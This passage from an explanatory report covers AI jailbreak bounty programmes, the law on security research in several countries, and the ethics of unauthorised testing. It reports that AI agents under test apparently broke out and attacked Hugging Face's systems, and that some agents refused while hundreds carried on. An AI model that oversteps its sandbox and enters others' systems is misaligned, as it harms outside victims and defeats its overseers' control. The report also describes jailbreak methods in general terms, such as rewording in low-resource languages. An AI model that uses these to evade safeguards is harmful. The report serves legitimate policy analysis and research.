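| Extracting a copy of the model | 90% |
| Hidden instructions that hijack the model | 71% |
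| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Invented facts | 17% |

These percentages appear to describe at most the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws. If so, about 13 of the 264 vendors, or 5 per cent, accepted reports of jailbreaks. Vendors were most willing to hear about flaws that threaten their own property or resemble ordinary break-ins. The researchers also looked at 320 recorded public incidents involving these vendors' AI. Most concerned harmful content, which vendors were much less willing to discuss.

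Vendors have a practical reason not to pay for every jailbreak report. A security team can close a hole in a server and confirm that it is closed, but a model may respond to thousands of variations on a jailbreak, and blocking one can leave the rest working. A small company that paid for every variation could soon run out of money, though it could still read the reports without paying for them.

OpenAI applies a similar test. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. It does not make exceptions for flaws that only make the model rude or reveal information that is easy to find with a search engine.

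OpenAI runs private programmes for the jailbreaks that worry it most. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the programme's questions about biological dangers without setting off the safeguards. It covered one model in one product. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, moved it to newer models and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

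Anthropic also chooses its testers. In March, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offered them up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests) that drew out detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic gives them a set of questions and free access to a version of its latest model with the same safeguards customers encounter. Because they have permission to test these safeguards, the program achieves much of what the safe-harbour proposal asked for, though only for this small group and this one subject.

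In return, participants in Anthropic's programme may not reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Anthropic gives more freedom to people who find ordinary security flaws. Johnson quotes its disclosure policy, in which the company supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

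### Why developers want to choose

A developer can't see why someone is asking a question. Suppose a filter flags an account that has asked 40 times, in slightly different words, how to make a disease spread more easily. A careful researcher would do this to find out which wording gets past the safeguards, and so would someone who wanted the answer. That person could easily claim to be a researcher too.

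The test itself can also do harm. Azdoufal could prove that DJI's server was insecure by looking at his own vacuum. But someone who tests whether a chatbot will reveal how to make a weapon may end up with the instructions, and she might leak them by losing her laptop or showing them to the wrong colleague. A developer that provides the questions knows roughly what its testers will obtain and can have specialists check whether the answers are accurate.

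Publishing a universal jailbreak is also dangerous, because people with quite different aims can use it. The FLARE-AI team found that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company began accepting reports in May 2025 of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums. Anthropic could block a jailbreak once it knew about it, but anyone who had read the post could already have used it.

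These are strong reasons to vet people who test whether AI systems will help make biological weapons, but poor reasons to vet someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women or an image generator copies film stills. Her findings wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and if she published them, the company would be the most likely to suffer. Developers that forbid all these tests in the same terms are applying a precaution against rare catastrophes to ordinary criticism as well.

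### Why outsiders want to choose for themselves

A company that selects its testers also decides what they look for. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private programmes could reveal a great deal about five or ten biology questions without revealing anything about how a model talks to a teenager who is thinking of suicide. OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers, but Johnson reports that the company commissions their work and that some may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

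Applicants can find it difficult to learn why a company turned them away. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI improved their chances, and say that some applicants to such programmes never heard back. This impression doesn't prove favouritism, but applicants have no reason to abandon it if a company doesn't reply to them or explain its decisions.

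Narrow selection also leaves flaws undiscovered. Independent researchers showed that people could get past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. A team chosen mainly from English-speaking universities might have taken much longer to try this. No company can recruit a tester for every language and way of life among its users, but many users could test the system from their own accounts.

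The public may also never learn what the chosen testers found. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when developers give outsiders access to confidential information, they usually do so under individual contracts that few people see. The developers can influence what the outsiders examine, when they examine it and what they publish. OpenAI set similar terms for METR's investigation into the Hugging Face attack, though METR could publish a report. Under an agreement like Anthropic's, the public could not tell whether a programme had received 50 serious jailbreaks or none.

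Developers could fix this without publishing any jailbreaks. Each year, they could report how many jailbreaks they had confirmed, what subjects they covered and how long the repairs took. They could also let testers describe a jailbreak once it no longer works, unless an independent reviewer thinks the description would help people find others.

Strict safeguards also hinder people who aren't testing them, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse July's attack. Applying for access is little use to a company in the middle of a break-in, so developers that rely on vetting should approve in advance hospitals, security teams and others who may need such help in an emergency.

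Testers can be vetted and still be independent if the company doesn't do all the vetting. For the most dangerous subjects, a university or public body could vet and select applicants, while the developer supplied a monitored version of the model. For everything else, an ordinary account and a promise like HackerOne's should be enough. Brundage and colleagues also call for targeted safe harbours, on condition that testers follow established practice and remain liable for real harm.

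### A student finds a jailbreak

Hannah, a hypothetical graduate student, is studying whether chatbots are as careful in Welsh as in English. When she rewords a question about infectious disease, a popular chatbot starts giving her what look like instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

Typical terms of service don't allow the researcher's question, but HackerOne's safe harbour does if the developer has adopted it, the chatbot is in scope and she acted in good faith. Under the 2024 proposal, she would have registered her project first and listed disease among her subjects, so that anyone reviewing a flagged account could see what she was doing. She should still write such a plan for herself and her supervisor, because a dated plan is better evidence of her intentions than an explanation she gives after a suspension.

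She should stop asking about the pathogen as soon as she sees what the answer contains. One answer is enough to show that the safeguard failed, and she doesn't need to know whether the instructions would work. If she wants to find out whether the same wording gets past other restrictions, she can ask for something harmless that the chatbot also refuses, such as an insulting poem about an imaginary neighbour. The developer can try the dangerous questions itself.

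Permission from one developer doesn't cover other developers' chatbots. If she wants to try the jailbreak on three rival chatbots, she should check their rules first and use only the harmless request for a poem. She could also run an open model on her own computer, where she has no account to lose. But dangerous instructions are no safer on her laptop than on a company's website, so she should ask only for the poem there too.

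Hannah needs to keep the exact wording of her question, the date, and the name and version of the model. She should also note whether she used the website or another product, and which country she was in, because the FLARE-AI team learned that developers need these details to reproduce a flaw. She doesn't need to keep the chatbot's instructions, because the opening lines of the answer will show that it complied, and the developer can probably find the rest in its own records. She should delete any copy of the rest and tell the developer she has done so. If the chatbot had produced a sexual image of a child, she should not save even a sample, and should go to the authorities that handle such material.

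She should report the jailbreak that day through the developer's safety or security channel, even if its public bounty excludes jailbreaks. She can use FLARE-AI to warn other developers, but should give them only a general description at first. If her account is suspended, she can appeal and ask her supervisor to confirm what she was working on.

A private bounty might pay her $35,000 or $50,000, but she should read the non-disclosure agreement before applying because it could prevent her from publishing a chapter of her thesis. She can ask the company to confirm in writing that she may still describe what she found before she joined. If it refuses, she has to choose between the money and the chapter. Taking the money would be reasonable because the developer would still learn of the flaw, though the public might not.

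If she stays out of the programme, she can agree a publication date with the developer, as with other flaws. She can then report how often the safeguards failed in Welsh and in English, which models she tested and what the developers did about it. She should never publish the pathogen instructions, and should withhold the wording that produced them for as long as it works on any widely used model. Other researchers can ask her for the wording privately. A Welsh-speaking school choosing a chatbot needs to know that the safeguards are weaker in its language, and it can act on that without knowing how to get past them.

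## What computer-crime and copyright law allow

Even if a developer promises not to sue Hannah, prosecutors and other companies may still be able to take legal action against her, depending on the laws of one or more countries. Hacking laws are mostly about whether a tester had permission. Her motive and the harm she caused tend to matter later, when a prosecutor decides whether to charge her or a judge sentences her.

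### Access without authorisation

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It was partly inspired by *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Bradbury writes in Infosecurity Magazine that congressmen showed clips from the film on the House floor.

The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. Congress did not define authorisation. The basic offence requires neither a bad motive nor any damage, so a white-hat researcher can commit it by reading one record, even if they report it the same day. Committing the offence for profit carries a heavier sentence.

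In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second part of the offence. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department's rules allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that part of the database. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so a person who is allowed to access information does not commit this crime by doing so for a bad reason.

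The ruling protects researchers as well as corrupt police officers. It makes it much harder to treat a breach of a website's terms, such as Hannah's question about disease, as a federal crime. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too, so Bradbury goes too far in describing the decision as ruling such prosecutions out.

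It is also unclear whether the CFAA prohibits collecting data that a vendor has exposed by mistake. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a friend discovered that AT&T's website revealed an iPad owner's email address to anyone who entered the right device number. They collected about 114,000 addresses by trying one number after another, then gave them to a news site. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA. In 2014 an appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so it did not have to decide whether he had broken in. Carroll and Curry also tried another number when they looked up a McDonald's applicant, but they had first guessed a staff password, which looks much more like breaking in.

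### A promise from prosecutors

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers have to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to make the devices or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from a vendor doesn't qualify, even if the person doing it calls it research.

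Motive and harm therefore matter under the policy, although they are not part of the basic offence. Because of the word "primarily", the policy can also cover testers with mixed motives. CodeWall both reported McKinsey's flaw and used it to advertise itself, so a prosecutor could reasonably be unsure which purpose was the main one.

Under the policy, creating an account in breach of a company's terms is not a reason to charge a researcher. This changes if the company expressly withdraws permission, for instance in a letter that clearly tells her to stop, provided she receives and understands it. A server's owner should be able to tell a stranger to stop using it, but a company that dislikes criticism could send the same letter to a researcher who has only asked its chatbot rude questions.

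The policy doesn't change the Act, and a future administration could withdraw it. A company can also sue under the Act regardless of the policy. Bradbury warns that a ruling in such a suit could set a precedent for criminal cases.

Nearly every state also has a hacking law. In Missouri, a newspaper reporter found that a state website exposed more than 100,000 teachers' Social Security numbers. He had only looked at the page's source code, which any browser can display. The governor threatened him with prosecution, but the county prosecutor declined to charge him.

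Two penetration testers in Iowa had more trouble, even though the state had hired them to test its courthouses. When they broke into one in Dallas County, the sheriff had them charged with burglary and trespass, and they faced seven years in prison. The county reduced the charges and later dropped them. One of the testers, Justin Wynn, told Bradbury that he still has to explain the arrest to clients and that it kept him from buying a hunting rifle. Neither man was charged with hacking, but the case shows how a test can go wrong when the client and the local authorities have not agreed on who can permit it.

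### Digital locks

Copyright law can apply even when a tester breaks into only her own robot. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so decrypting a robot's software can break this law even if the tester never sells or shares a copy.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption allows good-faith security research on a device the researcher acquired lawfully, or on a system whose owner has agreed. The Justice Department based its definition of good faith on this branch of copyright law. The exemption covers what Ruth does to the robot on her kitchen table but not her use of the vendor's server, and it is no defence under the CFAA.

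The exemption also covers only security research. AI researchers petitioned for a similar exemption for trustworthiness research, which includes testing for discrimination, inaccuracy and harmful output. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection for this work. The Librarian rejected the petition in 2024, but the Copyright Office concluded that three common methods do not violate section 1201 by themselves: using jailbreaks, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs a council that took part in the process, considers this reasoning good news.

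This conclusion is useful to someone like Hannah, but other methods are still legally risky. A researcher may legally decrypt a robot's software to look for a way into its camera, but she may be breaking the law if she decrypts it to find out whether the robot recognises dark-skinned people less reliably. The second project is at least as easy to defend morally, and it doesn't harm anyone's security.

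The two federal policies can also lead to different results. Suppose an image company suspends an artist's account, as Midjourney did to Southen, and he opens another. He probably doesn't violate section 1201 by doing so. But if the company has also sent him a clear written order to stay away, federal prosecutors would no longer consider him authorised.

The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. The Copyright Office opened the previous round in June 2023, about 16 months before the decision, so on the same timetable the next round would start in mid-2026. Researchers who want to petition again have little time to prepare.

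### Britain's narrow defence

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. It has no defence for research. According to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* (2026), members of both houses of Parliament have repeatedly proposed one and then withdrawn their amendments. The campaign, which lobbies for reform, also reports that security minister Dan Jarvis said in December 2025 that the government was looking at creating a defence.

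In February 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a committee of MPs that the government was developing "a limited defence" to the offence of unauthorised access, according to TheyWorkForYou's transcript, *New Clause 18* (2026). In May the government announced that a National Security Bill would include the reform, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. That bill is separate from the National Security (State Threats) Bill that followed in June, which Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes as a law against bodies involved in threats from foreign powers.

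The proposed UK defence for researchers does appear to be limited. People briefed on the plans said in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* that it would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet, and that the researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a flaw. She would also have to be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and do the work herself. About 300 people hold the accreditation, 0.4 per cent of the sector's workforce.

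Under these rules a researcher could not confirm that a flaw was real, although even SharkNinja's policy allows this. It is also unclear whether a researcher who used an AI agent would count as doing the work herself. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may allow more.

The government is reportedly concerned that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. This is a reasonable concern, but a criminal would still have to convince a court that his story was true, and prosecutors could often use logs and emails to disprove a false one. CyberUp suggests that courts consider whether the benefits outweighed the harm, whether the tester took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, what she intended and whether she was competent. These criteria would protect a careful amateur, whom the reported plan would exclude regardless of her conduct.

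### Other European countries

Portugal changed its law in 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), a researcher who tests a system without the owner's permission can now avoid punishment if she meets certain conditions. She may act only to find flaws and must report them immediately. She may not install malware or flood a system with traffic. She must respect any data she comes across and delete it within 10 days after the flaw is fixed.

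Belgium has protected some unauthorised security research since 2023. The tester may do no more than is necessary to show the flaw, and must report it promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. She also needs the centre's agreement before publishing.

The Netherlands, like the United States, has kept the offence in law, and it relies on prosecutors to decide whether to charge a tester. Under a policy dating from 2013, they consider whether the tester acted in the public interest, whether her methods were proportionate and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

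CyberUp lists Germany among the countries that have secured protections, but this needs checking. The justice ministry published a draft exemption for security research in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed within days, before parliament could pass it. A tester in Germany should confirm that a later law exists before relying on it.

European law also imposes duties on vendors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to most connected products, including home robots and the vendors' servers they need to work. From December 2027, vendors must maintain a coordinated disclosure policy, provide an address for reports and repair flaws without delay. Hypershell, which told Alias that it was not accepting reports, would then have to accept them to sell new exoskeletons in the EU.

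Since September 2026, vendors have also had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in their product. This deadline does not apply when only a good-faith researcher has found the flaw, so it probably would not have made SharkNinja act faster. Britain is at an earlier stage. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government promised in its 28 October budget to consult next year on who should be liable for breaches.

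### When nobody meant to break in

As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to enter an outside company's systems. This is a serious obstacle to charges under the CFAA, which requires intentional access. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to Justice Department guidance quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). An AI agent can't be a defendant, and the people who could be charged learned of the break-ins afterwards. Sokhansanj thinks Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, 2026).

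The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. The comparison is powerful, but it assumes the knowledge that prosecutors would have to prove. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employee because courts can attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. Nobody has established that courts can do the same with an agent's written reasoning. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who helped develop its approach to good-faith research, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such incidents under present law.

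Some lawyers think the Act's recklessness provision could solve this problem. An analysis on Mondaq (2026) argues that a company might be liable if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, gives it hacking tasks and leaves it some connection to the internet. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so recklessness about the access itself is not enough.

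The two court cases in the analysis are of limited use for judging OpenAI, because both defendants meant to send software to other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to attack practice targets. Robert Morris did not intend his 1988 worm to cripple the early internet, but he released it to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 case, a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a software update that it had deliberately sent and that had allegedly damaged a car.

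Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that after several such incidents, companies can no longer claim ignorance. This argument applies more strongly to OpenAI, which restarted its tests after an escape, than to Anthropic. But a company can know an escape is possible without intending one, so a court might have to stretch the statute to convict.

A civil claim may be more promising. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), hesitantly compares the companies to a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage. The comparison fits civil law quite well, since the keeper of a dangerous animal often has to pay for the harm it does, even if he never intended any. The CFAA allows victims to sue, but only over a violation of the Act, which brings back the problem of intent. A negligence claim avoids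 that problem because the victim has to show only that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage.

A California law, AB 316, prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously, according to *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. This division is sensible, because OpenAI's decision to restart its tests should be judged by what a laboratory could have foreseen.

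### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill the gap (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

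The phrase "had reason to know" matters because, if only actual knowledge counted, a laboratory could protect itself by never testing its models' hacking abilities. But the bill could cause trouble for developers who publish their models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress in September that the government can't punish people who create something lawfully if a criminal then alters it. He wants to concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes, which would leave out the accidents in July.

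The bill would also affect penetration testers who use agents. If an agent moved from a client's network into a neighbour's, its operator might lack the intent the current Act requires but could be liable for recklessness under the bill. This seems fair if she ignored an obvious risk, but courts would need to distinguish her from someone who set firm limits that failed.

Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, partly because such laws are supposed to treat all technologies alike. Other experts told Johnson that the Federal Trade Commission could treat break-ins by agents as an unfair business practice and fine the developers. In September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) urged Congress more generally to close gaps in existing law and concentrate on risks that incidents have already demonstrated. It points out that well-known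 precautions, such as stronger sandboxes and monitoring, could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack. This approach has the advantage that a court can check whether a laboratory took such precautions without first deciding what an agent intended.

### What state AI laws leave out

States have been writing their own AI laws, mainly to prevent catastrophes. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) examined ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills require large developers to assess and reduce severe risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

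Most of the bills apply only to disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary penetration tests fall far below these thresholds. But Disclose.io expects developers to block the abilities that could lead to such a disaster, and a researcher with a signed contract needs many of the same abilities. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that laboratories were refusing hacking requests before the bills existed.

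Connecticut's law has the best wording for testers. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, that impairs data or a system, so a test within an agreed scope doesn't count. Even so, a developer there may refuse to help with an authorised test. A legislature could go further by requiring developers to give professional testers a way to prove they have permission.

### Ruth's robot in three countries

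Ruth's case shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that she expected the key from her robot to give access only to her own recordings, and that the vendor has no disclosure policy permitting testing.

| What Ruth does | United States | United Kingdom | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past a lock on her own robot to look for security flaws | Allowed by the copyright exemption | Not a hacking offence, though copyright law may apply | Not a hacking offence, though copyright law may apply |
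| Uses the key once and unexpectedly sees other homes listed | Probably no crime, because she did not intend it | Probably no crime, because she did not know | Probably no crime |
| Connects again to confirm the flaw | Unsettled; federal prosecutors would probably leave her alone, but the vendor could sue | Probably a crime, with no research defence | Protected if she reports at once and meets the other conditions |
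| Plays a stranger's recording | Hard to present as good-faith research | Probably a crime | Probably outside the protection |

The second row fits Azdoufal's first, accidental contact with strangers' vacuums. The countries' laws differ most on the third row, where a careful tester has the best reason to continue. The British reform would not help Ruth, since she has no accreditation and her second connection isn't a scan.

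More than one column may apply to a tester at once. Azdoufal was in Spain, the robots he found were in 24 countries, and the vendor was Chinese. A country can usually prosecute if either the tester or the computer is on its territory, and a Portuguese exemption doesn't bind a British prosecutor. Written permission from the vendor would solve most of these legal problems, so it is worth asking for even if the vendor seems unlikely to reply.

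### Lawful and right

Suppose Ruth never connects to the server. She works out from her own robot's software that its key would open every customer's camera, and sells the discovery to a broker who supplies governments with ways into people's devices. American law generally allows such sales if she complies with export controls and isn't knowingly helping someone commit a crime. The sale is still hard to defend, because the broker's customers will pay only while the flaw stays open. She profits from leaving thousands of families exposed and keeps what she found from the vendor.

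Suppose Ruth lives in Britain and reports the flaw, and the vendor replies that one robot's key can't open another. Her friend Mark owns the same model, lives alone and agrees to let her try. She connects once, sees the name of his robot, disconnects and sends the vendor a screenshot. Mark can authorize access to his robot but not to the vendor's server, so Ruth has probably committed a crime. She would still have been right to do it, because she showed the vendor that it was wrong without looking at any stranger's data.

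## The arguments for and against breaking in without permission

Ruth's test on Mark's robot is easy to defend, but most testers who break into other people's systems have a weaker case. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about such break-ins since at least 1988, when some said that Robert Morris's worm had helped everyone by exposing the early internet's flaws.

### Trespass and privacy

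Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, answered Morris's defenders in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (Spafford, 1990), arguing that breaking into a computer is wrong even if it does no obvious damage and leads to better security. He compares the intruder to a burglar who tries every door on a street until one opens, then searches the drawers inside, and who isn't excused by the owner's poor locks.

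Spafford also rejects the idea that good results can justify a break-in. He imagines a government that beheads a hundred randomly chosen smokers on live television. Hundreds of thousands of other smokers might quit and live longer, but almost everyone would still condemn the killings. He adds that we can't know all the results of an act when we have to decide whether to do it.

The example shows that good results can't justify everything, but they might still justify a small wrong. Reading the serial number of a stranger's vacuum is more like stepping on their lawn than executing someone. Spafford himself takes results into account when they are serious enough. He makes an exception for someone who breaks into a computer to get medical data that could save a life, if nobody with access can be found. In his summary he calls such a break-in ethical, but in the paper itself he calls it a wrong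 that prevents a greater one, like killing in self-defence.

In *Hacking as Politically Motivated Digital Civil Disobedience*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that even a harmless intrusion is a trespass on a physical machine that belongs to someone else. He also thinks it is unnecessary, because public-spirited hackers could learn as much by hacking each other or working for a software company. This second argument works well against CodeWall, which was already advertising for volunteers when it entered McKinsey's assistant. It is weak against Azdoufal, because he could not have learned from a friend's computer that DJI's server accepted one household's key for thousands of others.

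A vendor can object to a break-in as trespass, but its customers can object that it invades their privacy. The Alias team trespassed on Hypershell's system when it logged in to the company's support mailbox, and it also invaded the privacy of anyone whose message was among the 20 emails it fetched. Hypershell could have forgiven the trespass, but it could not forgive the invasion of privacy on its customers' behalf.

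The burglary comparison also leaves out the people with the most to lose, because a house mostly contains its owner's belongings, while a vendor's server contains other people's data. The vendor is more like a storage company whose customers discover that every key opens every locker. A customer who tries her key on a friend's locker, with the friend beside her, has done something different from one who opens a stranger's locker and looks through the boxes.

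### The word of an intruder

A person responsible for an important computer can't assume that an intruder was merely curious. As Spafford points out, an intruder who had done damage would also claim to have been "just looking". The defender therefore has to allow for serious damage and check everything.

At Hugging Face, for example, staff rebuilt machines and replaced keys before they knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They later learned that OpenAI had meant no harm, but they had already spent time on the work.

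A tester is only partly to blame for this work, however. The flaw in McKinsey's assistant had been open for more than two years, so McKinsey would have had good reason to look for earlier intruders even if CodeWall had reported the flaw without breaking in. But CodeWall's agent also left tracks, which McKinsey had to tell apart from anyone else's. A tester can help by giving the vendor a list of exact times and commands, but the vendor still has to check that the list is complete.

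Testers can offer some evidence of good intentions by acting openly. Himma argues that political protesters show they are acting on principle when they break a law publicly and accept the punishment. Carroll and Curry published their account of the McDonald's hiring site under their own names, which a thief would be unlikely to do. The researcher who tested the Shark vacuums used a pseudonym, but that is weak evidence of bad intentions, because even careful testers have legal reasons to hide their identities.

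A tester's openness is also better evidence of his motives than of what he did. CodeWall publicised its break-in as widely as it could, but outsiders still don't know how many search histories its agent read.

### What if everyone did it?

Spafford proposes judging any break-in by asking whether it would be sensible and proper if everyone did the same. He imagines vigilantes who continually try to break into the homes in his neighbourhood to show that burglars could get in. The residents would be no safer and would get no peace.

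Whether breaking in would be acceptable if everyone did it depends on how one describes the act. Entering any server that looks interesting would clearly be unacceptable. Trying a key on a consenting friend's robot after the vendor has denied the flaw would be fine, because if every tester did this, vendors would find a few odd entries in their records and their products would have fewer flaws. The day spent counting Shark vacuums is hard to defend, because if a thousand owners did the same, there would be a thousand lists of customers' serial numbers for criminals to steal.

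Spafford also thinks that locks and laws prevent only some burglaries, and that a shared respect for other people's property prevents many more. He worries that if the public admires people who break into computers for good reasons, others may come to think that a good reason is all they need. He cites the break-ins and worms that followed Morris's worm as evidence, but says only that the publicity may have inspired them.

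Himma raises a similar concern in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons* (2004). Attackers often work through other people's computers, and some victims enter those computers to find out who is responsible. If companies did this routinely, they could stop trusting each other, and an intrusion into a foreign government's machine could even cause an international crisis. But he acknowledges that acts that could lead to disaster usually don't.

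Relying on each tester's judgement can lead to unjustified break-ins even if most testers have good judgement. Suppose that 20 people independently consider an unjustified break-in, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead. There is then a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them breaks in, so the most confident person effectively makes the decision. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face and hundreds of others carried it out anyway. A tester can reduce this danger by first consulting someone who knows the field and has nothing to gain from the break-in.

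### Rescuing people who don't know they are in danger

Owners usually don't know when strangers can watch through their robots. If a tester can end the danger by entering a server for a minute, insisting on permission may seem heartless.

Himma describes a case in which entering someone's property is clearly right. A man is throwing petrol bombs at a woman's house while her child is inside. He is standing on the land of a neighbour who is away, and the woman can stop him only by going onto that land. She may do so, even though the neighbour has done nothing wrong and has not agreed. Himma draws a general rule from this, the Necessity Principle, which allows a person to infringe an innocent person's right if four conditions hold:

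1. The act is reasonably likely to achieve something of great moral value.
2. The interest that the right protects is worth significantly less.
3. There is no way to achieve the same good without infringing the right.
4. The person otherwise shows proper respect for the other's rights.

Anyone who breaks in must also have adequate reason to believe beforehand that the conditions hold. Himma applied this rule to tracing attackers and concluded that private companies usually should not enter innocent people's computers to do it, because skilled attackers hide behind several layers of machines and the search would probably fail.

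He was not writing about security testing, but his rule is useful there because it separates looking for a danger from responding to one. The woman could see the petrol bombs, but CodeWall had no particular reason to think that anyone was in danger when it chose McKinsey, and neither did Carroll and Curry when they guessed a password. They were looking for a danger, and finding one can't justify the search.

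Azdoufal had better grounds when he connected again to show The Verge's reporter what he could see, because by then he knew about the flaw. But a few volunteers' robots would have been enough to show it, so connecting to the thousands of others that his laptop catalogued did not meet the third condition.

A researcher could object that nobody can have evidence of a hidden flaw without looking for it. This rule can indeed leave flaws undiscovered, because an owner's hired testers can miss them, as McKinsey's did. But a tester can often find evidence without entering a system. CodeWall could have sent McKinsey the list of functions that required no login and asked whether the missing requirement was intentional. If McKinsey had ignored the question, CodeWall would have had a better reason to go further.

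Spafford doubts that anyone needs to break in to draw attention to a security flaw. A month before releasing his worm, Morris had reported a flaw in a program for transferring files, and an official fix was available within weeks. This counts strongly against Morris, but some robot vendors, such as Hypershell, refuse reports altogether. A tester facing such a vendor still has to try a coordinator or a journalist before claiming there was no other way.

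### The public's interest and the vendor's

In 1992, ACM, a professional society for people who work in computing, told its members to access computing resources only when authorised. When it next updated its code of ethics, in 2018, it added an exception for access that the public good requires.

ACM's *Case Study* on disrupting malware describes a fictitious case in which breaking in without permission might be justified. A web-hosting company called Rogue Services knowingly rents space to criminals and ignores repeated requests to stop, and its country's laws don't adequately forbid this. Several security companies and government organisations finally release a worm that shuts down Rogue's machines and destroys much of the data on them. ACM finds the unauthorised access consistent with the public good, partly because the worm's makers had limited its spread. But some of Rogue's clients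 were honest shops, and ACM says they could rightly object to losing their data.

This story offers little support for a lone tester, because the group had tried other remedies first, included public authorities and knew that Rogue was causing harm. ACM also relies on the group's "compelling belief" that it was serving the public, which is a risky standard because people who do harm often believe this too.

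The public has a strong interest in knowing whether products are safe. Testers can usually check a robot's safety by buying one. The Binghamton and Alias teams, for example, tested robots in their own possession. But nobody can buy a copy of McKinsey's server, so outsiders have to rely on what the company tells them unless it lets an independent tester examine the server.

A vendor that chooses its own testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their private bounties, has a conflict of interest. Its refusal to permit a test therefore should not settle whether the test is in the public interest.

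But testers can have conflicts of interest too, as CodeWall and MedSec did. If a vendor's stake in the outcome means it shouldn't be the only judge, the same applies to a tester. It would be better to leave the decision to someone with no stake in it, such as a regulator or a national cybersecurity centre. The case for a tester acting alone is strongest where no such body exists or none will respond.

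### The hacker tradition

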